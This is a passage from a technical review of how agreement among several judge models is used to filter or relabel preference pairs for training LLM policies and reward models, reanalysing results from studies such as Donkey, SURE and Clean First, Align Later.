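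Training on about 6,000 consensus pairs gave a score almost four points higher than training on a similar number of pairs labeled by either judge alone. Both judges chose the same winners in the consensus pairs, so Skywork-Reward alone would have given those pairs the same labels. The advantage over the Skywork-Reward set must therefore come from the selection of pairs. If that set was reduced to 6,000 pairs by random sampling, ArmoRM preferred the other response in about 2,200 of them.

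The full Skywork-Reward set still had the highest average, 56.4 against 55.9. Yin and Shi describe consensus labels as more data-efficient, and training on them does use fewer pairs, but both judges had to label all 10,000 pairs to find the 6,300 on which they agreed. A developer who already has 10,000 pairs would pay for twice as much judging, discard 37% of the data, and get about the same average score.

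Which set is better also depends on the test. The consensus policy led the full Skywork-Reward policy by 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed it by 5.1 on Arena-Hard. The Skywork-Reward policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 15% longer. The AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for length, but the Arena-Hard score is a plain win rate, so longer answers may explain part of the Skywork-Reward policy's lead there.

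### How much the disputed pairs are worth

Four of the runs in the table used the same labels on the 6,300 consensus pairs and differed only in how they treated the other 3,700. The average was 56.4 with Skywork-Reward's labels on the disputed pairs, 55.9 when Yin and Shi dropped these pairs, and 54.6 with either ArmoRM's labels or random ones.

Yin and Shi compare the random labels with Skywork-Reward's and conclude that individual preferences contain real information, though less than the consensus does. ArmoRM's labels do not support this, because they did no better than random ones. Skywork-Reward's advantage also comes entirely from Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, random labels on the disputed pairs scored 51.2, higher than either judge's own labels.

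These differences are small enough to be partly noise. Meng and colleagues trained a larger Gemma 2 model with SimPO at three learning rates, and its AlpacaEval 2 score ranged from 71.0 to 72.4. Yin and Shi's averages imply that the Skywork-Reward policy scored 58.4 on Arena-Hard with 2,000 pairs and 57.1 with 6,000, although more data should have helped. The consensus set's lead of almost four points at equal size is less likely to be noise, since it appears against both single judges.

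### Adding a third and a fourth judge

Requiring more judges to agree made the results worse. With two judges, 6,300 pairs remained and the policy scored 52.2 on AlpacaEval 2. With three, 4,000 pairs remained and the score was 50.8, and with four, 3,000 pairs remained and the score was 46.7. Yin and Shi attribute the decline to the shortage of data. However, the stricter sets also contain easier and perhaps less varied pairs, and the experiment did not hold the number of pairs fixed.

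The results for Skywork-Reward alone give a rough estimate of the effect of dataset size. With Skywork-Reward as the only judge, the policy scored 39.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with 2,000 pairs, 47.2 with 6,000 and 48.2 with 10,000. Linear interpolation between the first two scores gives a drop of about 5.5 points from 6,000 pairs to 3,000. Scores on the consensus sets also fell by 5.5 points between two judges and four, so the loss of data could explain the whole decline.

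The steps in between fit the line less well. It predicts a loss of 3.6 points at 4,000 pairs, but the three-judge set lost only 1.4, possibly because its labels were cleaner. Adding the fourth judge removed another 1,000 pairs and lowered the score by 4.1 points, more than twice what the line predicts. Chance or a loss of variety could explain the larger drop, and the line itself is based on only two scores from one judge. The line predicts that Skywork-Reward would score about 41.7 with 3,000 pairs, five points below the four-judge set, so the strictly filtered pairs still seem more useful than the same number of ordinary ones.

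Each extra judge also has fewer wrong labels left to remove. If each judge independently finds the better response with probability 0.755, as in the earlier example, about 90% of unanimous labels are right with two judges, 97% with three and 99% with four. At these rates, given the actual sizes of the sets, the third judge would remove about 470 wrong labels and 1,800 right ones, and the fourth about 100 wrong labels and 900 right ones.

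A developer could separate the two explanations by drawing random samples of 4,000 and 3,000 pairs from the two-judge set. If models trained on these samples scored as low as those trained on the three- and four-judge sets, size would be enough to explain the decline. If they scored higher, the stricter selection itself would be lowering the scores.

Another option is to start with more prompts, so that every rule yields the same number of pairs. Getting 6,000 pairs would take about 9,500 prompts and 19,000 comparisons with two judges, and about 20,000 prompts and 80,000 comparisons with four. Yin and Shi suggest generating more candidate responses or weighting each pair by how many judges agree.

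### A dissenting judge and a different evaluator

A judge that often disagreed with Skywork-Reward could still produce useful labels. Gemma3-4b, a small Google model, was one of the judges with low agreement, but a policy trained on its labels alone scored 54.8 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than policies trained on any of the consensus sets. The judge and the policy belong to the same model family, which may have helped. Adding this judge to a panel that required unanimity would only have removed pairs on which the others agreed.

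The scores also depend on the language model used for scoring. Yin and Shi used Qwen2-72B, which agreed with human judgments 67.9% of the time in their measurements, slightly above the 65.7% reported for a single human annotator. They repeated the AlpacaEval 2 test with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with human judgments 69.1% of the time.

| Policy | Score from Qwen2-72B | Score from Llama 3.1 70B |
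|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| ArmoRM, full set | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, full set | 48.2 | 52.8 |
| Two-judge consensus | 52.2 | 51.4 |

Both evaluators score all the trained policies far above the base model, but they differ on which one is best. With Llama as the evaluator, the consensus policy trails Skywork-Reward by 1.4 points instead of leading it by four. The test is also partly circular. If the consensus pairs capture preferences that language models share, a language model will give high scores to a policy trained on them, even if people don't share those preferences.

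Yin and Shi repeated the training on two Qwen2.5 models. Training on the consensus labels raised the average score from 39.4 to 42.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 54.0 to 59.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose tests included mathematics. Training on DPO-Mix, an existing preference dataset, lowered the smaller model's average slightly and the larger model's by two points. These results are good evidence that Donkey works with other policies, but they don't show that consensus labels are better than a single judge's, because the comparison was with a different dataset.

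The experiment also didn't train a separate reward model, since SimPO trains the policy directly. Xue and colleagues trained something closer to one, a model that scores products, using the Bradley-Terry loss and about 4,400 pairs on which two judges agreed in both orders. Training on judged pairs improved the model, but they didn't test whether a majority rule or a single judge would have worked as well.

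### Close pairs or wide gaps

A developer can avoid most disputes between judges by pairing a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Yin and Shi tried this on the Donkey prompts, replacing the losing response with one from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The resulting policy scored 52.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, almost the same as with close pairs. However, it solved only 16.8% of the Math500 mathematics problems, compared with 21.4% after training on close pairs and 19.6% before any of this training.

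In other experiments, wide quality gaps worked better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, paired the responses of seven Qwen 2.5 models in every combination and always labelled the larger model's response as the winner. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of the 21 resulting datasets. Its average performance on 11 tests rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training on pairs from the largest model (72 billion parameters) and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the model worse than it was before training.

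Geng and colleagues suspect that this happened because both responses were much better than what the trained model could write, and DPO made both of them less likely. GPT-4o's answers were presumably also much better than Gemma-2-2B's, yet training on Donkey helped. One reason may be that Yin and Shi's judges scored the responses themselves, whereas model size is a weak indicator of which of two similar responses is better. The different training methods may also matter.

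*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise reports poor results from pairs with small differences in reward. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave a pair low priority if even one source of reward gave its two responses similar scores. Policies trained on the best 10% of UltraFeedback scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on the whole dataset.

When one model is much stronger than the other, a developer may not need judges to choose between their responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of models, built preference pairs for its reasoning model by always choosing the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A panel is more useful for close pairs, where knowing which model wrote a response isn't enough to tell whether it is better. But judges agree least on close pairs, so the unanimous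 rule mostly discards the pairs for which the developer most needs their help.

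## Unanimous labels checked by people: a reward model for grammar correction

The agreement rates in the Donkey experiment do not measure how many of the consensus labels were right. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) applied the unanimous rule to a narrower task, grammar correction. Three judge models compared pairs of corrections, and the researchers trained a reward model only on pairs with a 3–0 verdict. Four human annotators then checked a sample of the kept pairs and a sample of the discarded 2–1 pairs.

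### Corrections that differ from the reference

A sentence with grammatical errors usually has several good corrections. ERRANT, a widely used measure, compares the edits a system made with those in a human-written reference, so a good correction that differs from the reference gets a low score.

Rating edits one by one can also hide a bad correction. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) gives the example of a student who asked whether people with a hereditary disease should "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives". One system's correction ended "keep it a secret or inform their relatives" and another's "keep it a secret from their relatives". The two tied for first when annotators rated the edits, but the second came last when they rated whole sentences.

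That example comes from SEEDA, a benchmark with 5,347 pairwise judgments by three native English speakers. When judging whole sentences, people ranked a set of fluent human rewrites first and GPT-3.5's corrections second among 14 sets of corrections. ERRANT's scores placed them 14th and 12th.

### From 8,093 pairs to 2,400

Ryu and colleagues took sentences with at least two errors from two collections, BEA-2019 and JFLEG. They left out the source of SEEDA's sentences. The candidates for each sentence were human references, the outputs of correction systems, and two corrections by GPT-4o, one with minimal edits and one rewritten more freely.

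The judges were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each saw the original sentence, a list of its known errors and two candidate corrections. The judge recorded which errors each candidate had fixed, compared the candidates on grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning, and named an overall winner. The instructions excluded the amount of editing as a criterion and did not allow ties, even between equally good corrections.

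The three judges agreed on the overall winner in 4,846 of 8,093 pairs, or 59.9%, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. Ryu and colleagues then drew 2,400 of the unanimous pairs at random for training, so requiring unanimity didn't leave them short of data, though it may have done so in the larger Donkey panels. But the judges had to give over 24,000 verdicts, about ten for every pair in the training set.

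### Training the reward model and testing it

The reward model, SURE, is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder from Microsoft. It reads the original sentence with one correction and outputs an overall score plus separate scores for grammar, faithfulness and fluency. The training loss is

L = L_pair + 0.5 L_critic + 0.2 L_span.

L_pair pushes the winner's overall score above the loser's, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. L_critic does the same for the three separate scores, and L_span trains the model to predict whether a correction fixed each marked error. Judges had to be unanimous only on the overall winner, and a majority was enough for the other labels. L_critic and L_span added little, so most of SURE's performance comes from the unanimous pairs.

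The table shows the share of SEEDA's whole-sentence comparisons in which each measure chose the same correction as people. The last column also includes the fluent human rewrites and GPT-3.5's corrections.

| Measure | Standard systems | With fluent corrections added |
|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 58.8% | 51.7% |
| SOME, trained on human ratings | 78.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ranking whole sentences | 73.6% | 74.8% |
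| GPT-4, told to focus on fluency | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| SURE | 80.9% | 80.8% |

SURE did better than GPT-4.1-mini, one of the three judges that labelled its training data, though GPT-4.1-mini used a different prompt in this test. Prompts make a noticeable difference. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024), the source of the GPT-4 figures, telling GPT-4 to focus on fluency raised its accuracy on the standard systems from 78.4% to 81.9%.

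Human labels still gave a slightly better reward model. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained one on four fifths of SEEDA's judgments at a time and tested it on the rest. It reached 84% with the fluent corrections included, about three points more than SURE. It had the advantage that its training and test data came from the same annotators and correction systems.

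These results show that unanimous labels can train a good reward model for this task, but not that the labels had to be unanimous, because Ryu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on majority labels or on one judge's labels. The evidence for keeping only unanimous labels comes from checking the labels themselves.

### What the four annotators chose

The four annotators saw 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. For each pair, they could choose either correction or call the pair difficult. A consensus required at least three annotators to choose the same correction.

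| | Kept pairs (3–0) | Discarded pairs (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus matched the judges' label | 24 | 11 |
| Human consensus contradicted the judges' label | 7 | 8 |
| No human consensus on a winner | 19 | 31 |

People reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. If both kinds of pair were equally clear to people, a difference that large would appear in fewer than 3% of samples. So the filter seems to select pairs on which people also tend to agree.

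Where the human checkers reached a consensus, it matched the judges' label in 77.4% of the kept, unanimous pairs (24 of 31) and 57.9% of the discarded, 2–1 pairs (11 of 19). Nearly a quarter of these unanimous labels were therefore wrong by human standards. The 2–1 labels were only slightly better than chance, and random guessing would match at least 11 of 19 about a third of the time.

Both percentages are rough because there are so few pairs. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 89% for the kept pairs and 36% to 77% for the discarded ones. If the two true rates were equal, a gap this wide would still appear about a fifth of the time. Estimating the kept pairs' 77% rate to within five percentage points would take about 270 pairs with a human consensus, so people would have to check more than 400.

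If the 50 kept pairs are typical of the training set, about 1,150 of its 2,400 labels agree with a human consensus and about 340 contradict one. The other 910 or so belong to pairs where people could not agree on a winner.

The alternative to the filter was to keep every pair and use the majority's label. Since 60% of the original pairs were unanimous, the human check implies that these labels would have matched the human consensus about 72% of the time. Requiring unanimity raised the agreement to 77%, a modest improvement for discarding 40% of the pairs.

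### A second check on SEEDA pairs

Ryu and colleagues also ran the three judges on SEEDA pairs, which already had human preferences. GPT-4.1-mini's choice matched the human preference on 76.0% of the pairs, Claude Haiku's on 80.5% and Grok's on 75.5%. The majority label matched on 79.0%, slightly less often than Haiku alone. Unanimous labels matched 83.1% of the time.

These percentages fit a sample of 200 pairs, so the judges must have agreed on 160 and been right on 133 of them. On the other 40, the majority was right 25 times, or 62.5%. A gap this large between unanimous and 2–1 labels would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so this check supports the filter more firmly than the four annotators' answers do. It gives little support to the 2–1 labels themselves. Across both checks, 36 of 59 matched people's choices, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the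 time. On the 40 split pairs, Haiku alone was right 28 times, three more than the majority.

The judges' mistakes also overlapped heavily, with all three wrong on 27 of the 200 pairs. If the judges had erred independently at these rates, all three would have been wrong on about two pairs, and nearly 98% of the unanimous labels would have been right.

Some of those 27 may be due to the human labels. Kobayashi and colleagues report that the SEEDA annotators agreed only moderately on whole sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. When an annotator makes an unusual choice, all three judges can be marked wrong for a sensible one. Even so, a developer can't treat each extra vote as independent confirmation.

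Many of the disputed pairs probably had no right answer. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two judges compare 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o with human references, and let them answer "equally valid". The judges agreed on 64% of cases, and people decided the rest. The published percentages imply that people called about 69% of the disputed cases equally valid, whereas the judges gave that verdict in 21% of the cases they agreed on.

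### Do the judges favour rewrites?

Language models asked to correct a sentence often change parts that were already correct. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) tries to reduce this over-correction. If judge models also favor unnecessary changes, they may choose a polished rewrite over a sound minimal correction, and the reward model will learn the same preference.

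Ryu and colleagues looked for this bias in pairs where people had reached a consensus between a rewrite and a more conservative correction. People preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of these pairs, and the judges preferred it in 66.7%. In seven of the eight pairs where the judges chose the rewrite, people chose it too. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the judges had no systematic bias toward rewrites.

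The percentages imply that the audit covered only 12 pairs. People chose the rewrite in ten and the judges in eight. They disagreed on four pairs, of which people chose the rewrite in three and the judges in one. A split at least that uneven would happen more than half the time if both were equally likely to choose rewrites. The 95% intervals, 55% to 95% for people and 39% to 86% for the judges, overlap widely. The audit gives no sign that the judges chose rewrites too often, but it could easily have missed such a bias.

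In the training data, rewrites won 601 times and lost 560 times against minimal edits, but won 518 times and lost 28 times against corrections classed as fluency edits. Many of those fluency edits are probably human references from JFLEG, which collects fluent corrections, while many of the rewrites are GPT-4o's. The judges may have been right to prefer GPT-4o's versions, or they may favour text written by a language model. Twelve pairs are too few to tell which explanation is correct. SURE ranked the fluent human rewrites in SEEDA above GPT-3.5's corrections, as people did, so any preference for model-written text was not strong enough to reverse that order.

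The judges may also give too little weight to faithfulness. In the 2,400 training pairs, the overall winner was also the better candidate on grammar in 2,367 and on fluency in 2,179, but on faithfulness in only 1,264. In almost half the pairs, the reward model was trained to prefer the correction that most of the judges considered less faithful to the original. That may often be reasonable, since leaving an error in place changes the meaning least. But a judge that undervalues meaning will also accept rewrites that alter it, and a second judge with the same priorities will accept them too.

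### How a shared leaning gets through the filter

The unanimous rule can strengthen a bias that all three judges share. Suppose a rewrite and a minimal edit are equally good, and each judge independently picks the rewrite 70% of the time. All three pick the rewrite with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and all three pick the minimal edit with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. The rule therefore keeps 37% of such pairs, and the rewrite is the preferred answer in 93% of those. The rewrite would be preferred in 70% of pairs if one judge labelled them, and in 78% if the majority vote did.

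If the judges tend to make the same choice on the same pair, the figure falls towards 70%, but not below it. Replacing one of the three independent judges with one that picks the rewrite only 30% of the time would also lower it to 70%. To offset the leaning further, the developer would need judges with different tastes, which models from three different brands may not have.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to choose the better sentence in pairs that native speakers had already compared. In one French pair about a painter's materials, 92% of the Quebec speakers preferred the version with "matériaux", but all three models chose the one with "médiums". Under the unanimous rule, that pair would enter a training set with the wrong label.

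High overall agreement with people can hide such errors. On 348 English pairs, the majority choice of Tang and Qu's three models matched the human majority 94.9% of the time, compared with 93.4% for panels of five people. But the models caught only 11% of the pairs whose official label people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so these two rates are imprecise. When the models' majority rejected a label that people supported, ten other language models were much more likely to get that pair wrong too.

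In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, including rewrites in the training data raised SURE's agreement with people by about two points when SURE compared a rewriting system with a traditional one. When SURE compared two traditional systems, including rewrites lowered agreement by 2.3 points on the edit-based judgments and 3.7 on the whole-sentence ones. A developer whose users want small, careful corrections might therefore do better with fewer rewrites in the training set, even if the judges labeled them correctly.

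## Dropping or relabelling the pairs that split the judges

In the grammar-correction checks, 2–1 labels were little better than guesses, so a developer has reason not to train on them unchanged. The developer can instead drop such a pair or flip its label by swapping y_w and y_l. Flipping requires an earlier label, which many developers have because they use a panel to check a public dataset that annotators or an older model have already labelled.

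*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning such datasets. Four of them use votes from six reward models chosen from the top of the public RewardBench ranking. Each model scores both responses and votes against the existing label if the rejected response scores higher. The "VoteMaj" methods act on a pair when at least four of the six models vote against its label, and the "VoteAll" methods only when all six do.

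| Votes against the label | VoteMaj, remove | VoteMaj, flip | VoteAll, remove | VoteAll, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 4 or 5 | remove | flip | keep | keep |
| 6 | remove | flip | remove | flip |

These methods act on disagreement between the panel and the old label rather than disagreement among the judges, so a pair that splits the judges 3–3 keeps its old label under all four. VoteMaj with flipping amounts to the majority rule, since it gives every pair the panel's majority label and uses the old label only to break ties. VoteMaj with removal is stricter, because it drops a pair whenever the majority disagrees with its old label.

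One of the other nine methods has a single judge, GPT-4o, score both responses out of ten. Another trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and marks the pairs with the lowest average score gap. The rest use simple measures, such as how many topic tags a prompt has.

### Removal against flipping

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets: Anthropic-HH (about 161,000 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (73,000), UltraFeedback (55,000) and HelpSteer2 (8,700). People labelled all of these except UltraFeedback, with AI assistance on PKU-SafeRLHF. For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the winning responses and then trained it further with DPO. A reward model from outside the panel scored the trained model's answers.

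| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| VoteAll, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| VoteAll, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| VoteMaj, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| VoteMaj, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

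VoteMaj with removal had the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Five of the ways of marking pairs had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers to 200 prompts with those of a baseline policy trained on the uncleaned data. They counted wins and ties together. Removal had the higher rate in 14 of the 20 comparisons and flipping in five. VoteMaj with removal won or tied on 65% to 77% of prompts, but it came first only on HelpSteer2. These rates overstate the improvement because ties count as successes, so a policy only as good as the baseline would score above 50%.

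The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to explain by label quality. Removing the pairs that all six reward models voted against cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair with four or more votes against it raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48. Two other reward models ranked these three policies in the same order, so the policies did differ. An unstable training run is one possible cause, and the published scores don't include the spread across repeated runs. The largest gap between removal and flipping, 8.48 versus 3.18, comes from this dataset and is the least trustworthy.

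VoteMaj with removal also worked well with other training methods, beating uncleaned data in 26 of 28 comparisons across seven alternatives to DPO. Across four other base models, it beat uncleaned data in 11 of 16 comparisons. Every base model improved on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

The benchmark has no run that removes the same number of pairs at random, so it can't separate the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of training on fewer. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) included such a control in an earlier experiment with one judge. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, and Devine trained on the prompts with the most consistent rankings. Training on the most consistent half gave an average score of 7.91 on a chat test in six languages, against 7.71 for all the prompts and 7.47 for a random half.

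### Did several judges beat one?

Yeh and Li conclude that several judges clean data better than one. With removal, VoteMaj beat GPT-4o on all four datasets, but VoteAll, which uses the same six judges, lost to GPT-4o on three. The threshold evidently mattered at least as much as the number of judges. The judges also differed in kind, since GPT-4o is a chat model given a general scoring prompt and the six are specialised reward models. Cleaning the data with one of the six would have shown how much the other five added.

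To explain the result, Yeh and Li examined pairs from Anthropic-HH on which GPT-4o and the panel disagreed. Often the two responses were about equally good, or both were harmful. Yeh and Li reason that a single judge keeps such a pair about half the time, whereas a panel splits on it and is more likely to remove it. But if six judges vote at random, at least four vote against the label only 22/64 = 34% of the time, so the panel would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge.

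The advantage of a panel may be that it keeps more correct labels than a single judge does. If each judge wrongly votes against a correct label 20% of the time, a single judge would remove 20% of the correctly labelled pairs, while four or more of six independent judges would vote against the label in only 1.7% of them.

The six judges were probably far from independent, though. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Three of Yeh and Li's six judges are versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The model that scored the policies is also a reward model and may share the judges' preferences.

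### When a flipped label is worth having

Flipping a label helps only if the opposite label is right. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), which introduced the voting method, lists six sources of unreliable labels: annotator mistakes, subjective questions, different criteria, different strictness in applying the same criteria, pairs in which both responses are harmful, and pairs in which both are false or irrelevant. Flipping corrects the mistakes, but it doesn't help when both responses are bad.

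The problem with a pair may be its prompt. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that VoteMaj had marked and 50 that it had kept. Many of the marked pairs had prompts such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. The responses to these were usually generic or invented, so neither order was worth learning. Some other marked pairs had correct labels, so flipping those labels made them wrong.

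Even when every pair has a better response, the panel must be much more accurate than the original labels for flipping to be reliable. Suppose the original labels are right 80% of the time and the panel's majority is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of pairs. Removing those pairs from a set of 10,000 leaves 7,400, of which 200 have wrong labels. Flipping their labels instead keeps the other 2,600, of which 1,800 then have right labels and 800 have wrong ones. This gives the developer about a third more data but raises the share of wrong labels from 2.7% to 10%. Half of the flips would be right if the panel were only 80% accurate, and more than nine in ten if it were 98% accurate.

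Flipping may also harm a reward model less than the benchmark suggests. The benchmark's policies first learned to imitate the winning responses, so a wrong flip made a policy copy the worse answer before DPO began. Reward-model training on pairs has no such imitation stage.

Liu and colleagues found that flipping the labels on discarded pairs and training on them improved a reward model. Their Skywork collection has 40 million pairs from public sources. People checked some of the labels with search engines and other tools, and a group of language models labelled more pairs after seeing similar human-checked examples. Reward models trained on these labels then helped sort the rest. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. A reward model trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and one trained on the kept pairs plus flipped pairs from the discarded pool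 averaged 88.6.

Extra volume alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement in an earlier version of the project. More likely, human-checked labels made the flips accurate. When Liu and colleagues had several language models filter a sample without human examples, the reward model improved by only 0.1 points, while human checking brought a gain of 2.3 points over the starting model. The 0.1-point result is also a reason not to expect much from a panel that only drops pairs.

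Reversal is easier to justify when one judge is consistently wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a method that learns a trust value for each annotator while training a reward model on comparisons of an agent's behaviour. A value near zero discounts the annotator's choices, and a negative value reverses them. If a judge is right only 20% of the time, its reversed labels are right 80% of the time, whereas the labels of a judge that guesses contain no information to recover. If all but one of the judges share a bias, the sound judge might look faulty and get a negative value.

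Developers can also relabel disputed pairs with a model trained on the undisputed ones. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this repeatedly for image generation, where one image may look better and the other may match the request more closely. The new labels reflect what the model learned from the undisputed pairs, including any bias in them. *VPO* (2026) instead keeps split pairs and softens their labels according to the votes on each side.

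### A rule that left 29% of the prompts

A developer who makes new pairs has no existing labels to flip and can only choose which pairs to keep. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) set a strict condition for keeping a pair in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They had found that leading chat models answer nearly every request for personal advice with reassurance, while people also challenge the person asking or give practical help, so they wanted pairs that would teach a model to vary its approach.

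For each situation, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrote six candidates, three of them with guidance derived from a human reply. A judge, Gemma 4 31B, then compared each candidate with the human reply on two scales from −2 to 2. One scale covers how comforting or challenging the advice is, and the other covers how well it supports a realistic view and the person's own decision. Let a and b be the sizes of the two differences, averaged over both orders of presentation. The winner is the candidate with the smallest a + b. A loser must satisfy

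a_w ≤ a_l, b_w ≤ b_l, and a_w + b_w + 2 ≤ a_l + b_l.

The first two conditions require the winner to dominate the loser, meaning it must be at least as close to the human reply on both scales. They work like the unanimous rule, with criteria in place of judges. The third requires a total lead of two points. If several candidates qualify as losers, the rule uses the one closest to the human reply.

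Suppose the winner has differences of 0 and 0.5. A candidate with differences of 1 and 1 is too close to be the loser, because its total of 2 is below the required 2.5. A candidate with 1.5 and 1 qualifies.

The two-point lead makes the other two conditions unnecessary. Neither difference can exceed 2, so a loser that was closer than the winner on one scale could not trail by two points in total. Prompts therefore dropped out because their candidates were too similar or all too far from the human reply, never because the two criteria conflicted.

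Of 6,610 prompts, 4,685 had no qualifying loser and four had fewer than two valid candidates. That left 1,921 pairs, or 29%, of which 1,825 went into training and the rest into validation. With two candidates per prompt instead of six, only 1,030 pairs were available for training. When Kumar and colleagues held the number of pairs at 1,030, six candidates were not consistently better than two, so the extra candidates helped mainly because fewer prompts dropped out.

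### Which prompts vanish?

Half the candidates in the study had guidance from a human reply, but 94% of the winners came from that half. This suggests that the surviving prompts were mostly ones on which the guidance brought the model closer to what a person had said.

Without guidance, at least one of six replies took the right approach in 97% of situations that called for support, but in only 8% of those that called for a challenge. On many supportive prompts, all six candidates were probably close to the human reply, so none was bad enough to be the rejected reply in a pair. On some of the prompts that needed a challenge, all six were probably too far from the human reply for any to lead by two points. If so, the rule removed prompts that the model always or never handled well. Requiring a two-point lead also excludes close pairs, from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions.

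A training set chosen this way may contain too many situations where reassurance is wrong. After training on the winners alone, the model pushed back in 39.5% of the situations where a judge considered it warranted, up from 13.5%. It also pushed back in 4.5% of the situations where the judge considered it unwarranted, up from 2.0%. Training on randomly chosen guided replies to the same prompts raised the two rates to 34.9% and 3.6%, so most of the change came from the guidance, the selection of prompts, or both, rather than from picking the best candidate.

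Kumar and colleagues trained on winning responses alone but used only prompts that also had a losing response, which this kind of training doesn't require. Repeating the run with the excluded prompts added back would show whether leaving them out made the model too ready to challenge people.

### Comparisons and separate scores

Kumar and colleagues also built pairs from absolute scores, for which the judge rated each reply separately. They tested both methods on 300 situations with two judges, Gemma and Qwen. When one judge's comparisons produced the pairs, the other judge agreed on which reply was better in 87% to 90% of them. When the pairs came from absolute scores, it agreed in 47% to 53%.

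Before the filter, leaving out ties, the judges agreed on the direction of preference for 88% of pairs with comparisons and 75% with absolute scores. Filtering for a wide gap should raise agreement, so the fall from 75% to about 50% is surprising. If the later check counted ties as failures, that would explain part of the fall.

Comparisons also require fewer repeated judgments than absolute scores. A candidate's advantage over other candidates for the same situation correlated at 0.71 between the two judges with comparisons and at 0.36 with absolute scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation after averaging k judgments as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation for single judgments. To reach 0.8, a developer would need about 1.6 judgments per candidate with comparisons and about seven with absolute scores.

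Comparisons, however, matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time and absolute scores 63% to 69%, a much smaller difference. Absolute scores were also fairly reliable when the judges rated the quality of the advice instead of its approach. The low confirmation rate is therefore a reason for caution about building pairs from absolute scores of a reply's style, but it doesn't rule out scoring in general.

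### Approval by k of n verifiers

A developer can require any number of votes between a majority and unanimity. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* proposes a panel of verifiers, judge models that specialise in factuality, safety, ethics or trustworthiness. A pair enters the training set only if at least k of the n verifiers approve it. Jain and colleagues' best rule for student feedback rejected an item if at least four of 14 votes were against it, so an item needed at least 11 approvals to pass.

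The proposal includes a proof that consensus can suppress corrupted labels exponentially "under mild assumptions". The usual argument for such a result assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently and that each approves a corrupted pair with a probability f below k/n. The probability that a corrupted pair gets through is then at most

exp(−2n(k/n − f)²).

This limit shrinks exponentially as the panel grows if k/n stays fixed. The table shows exact values, assuming that 20% of the pairs are corrupted and that each verifier independently approves 80% of the sound pairs and 20% of the corrupted ones.

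| Approvals required | Sound pairs kept | Corrupted pairs kept | Corrupted share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 97% | 18% | 4.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 82% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 of 4 | 41% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 8 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

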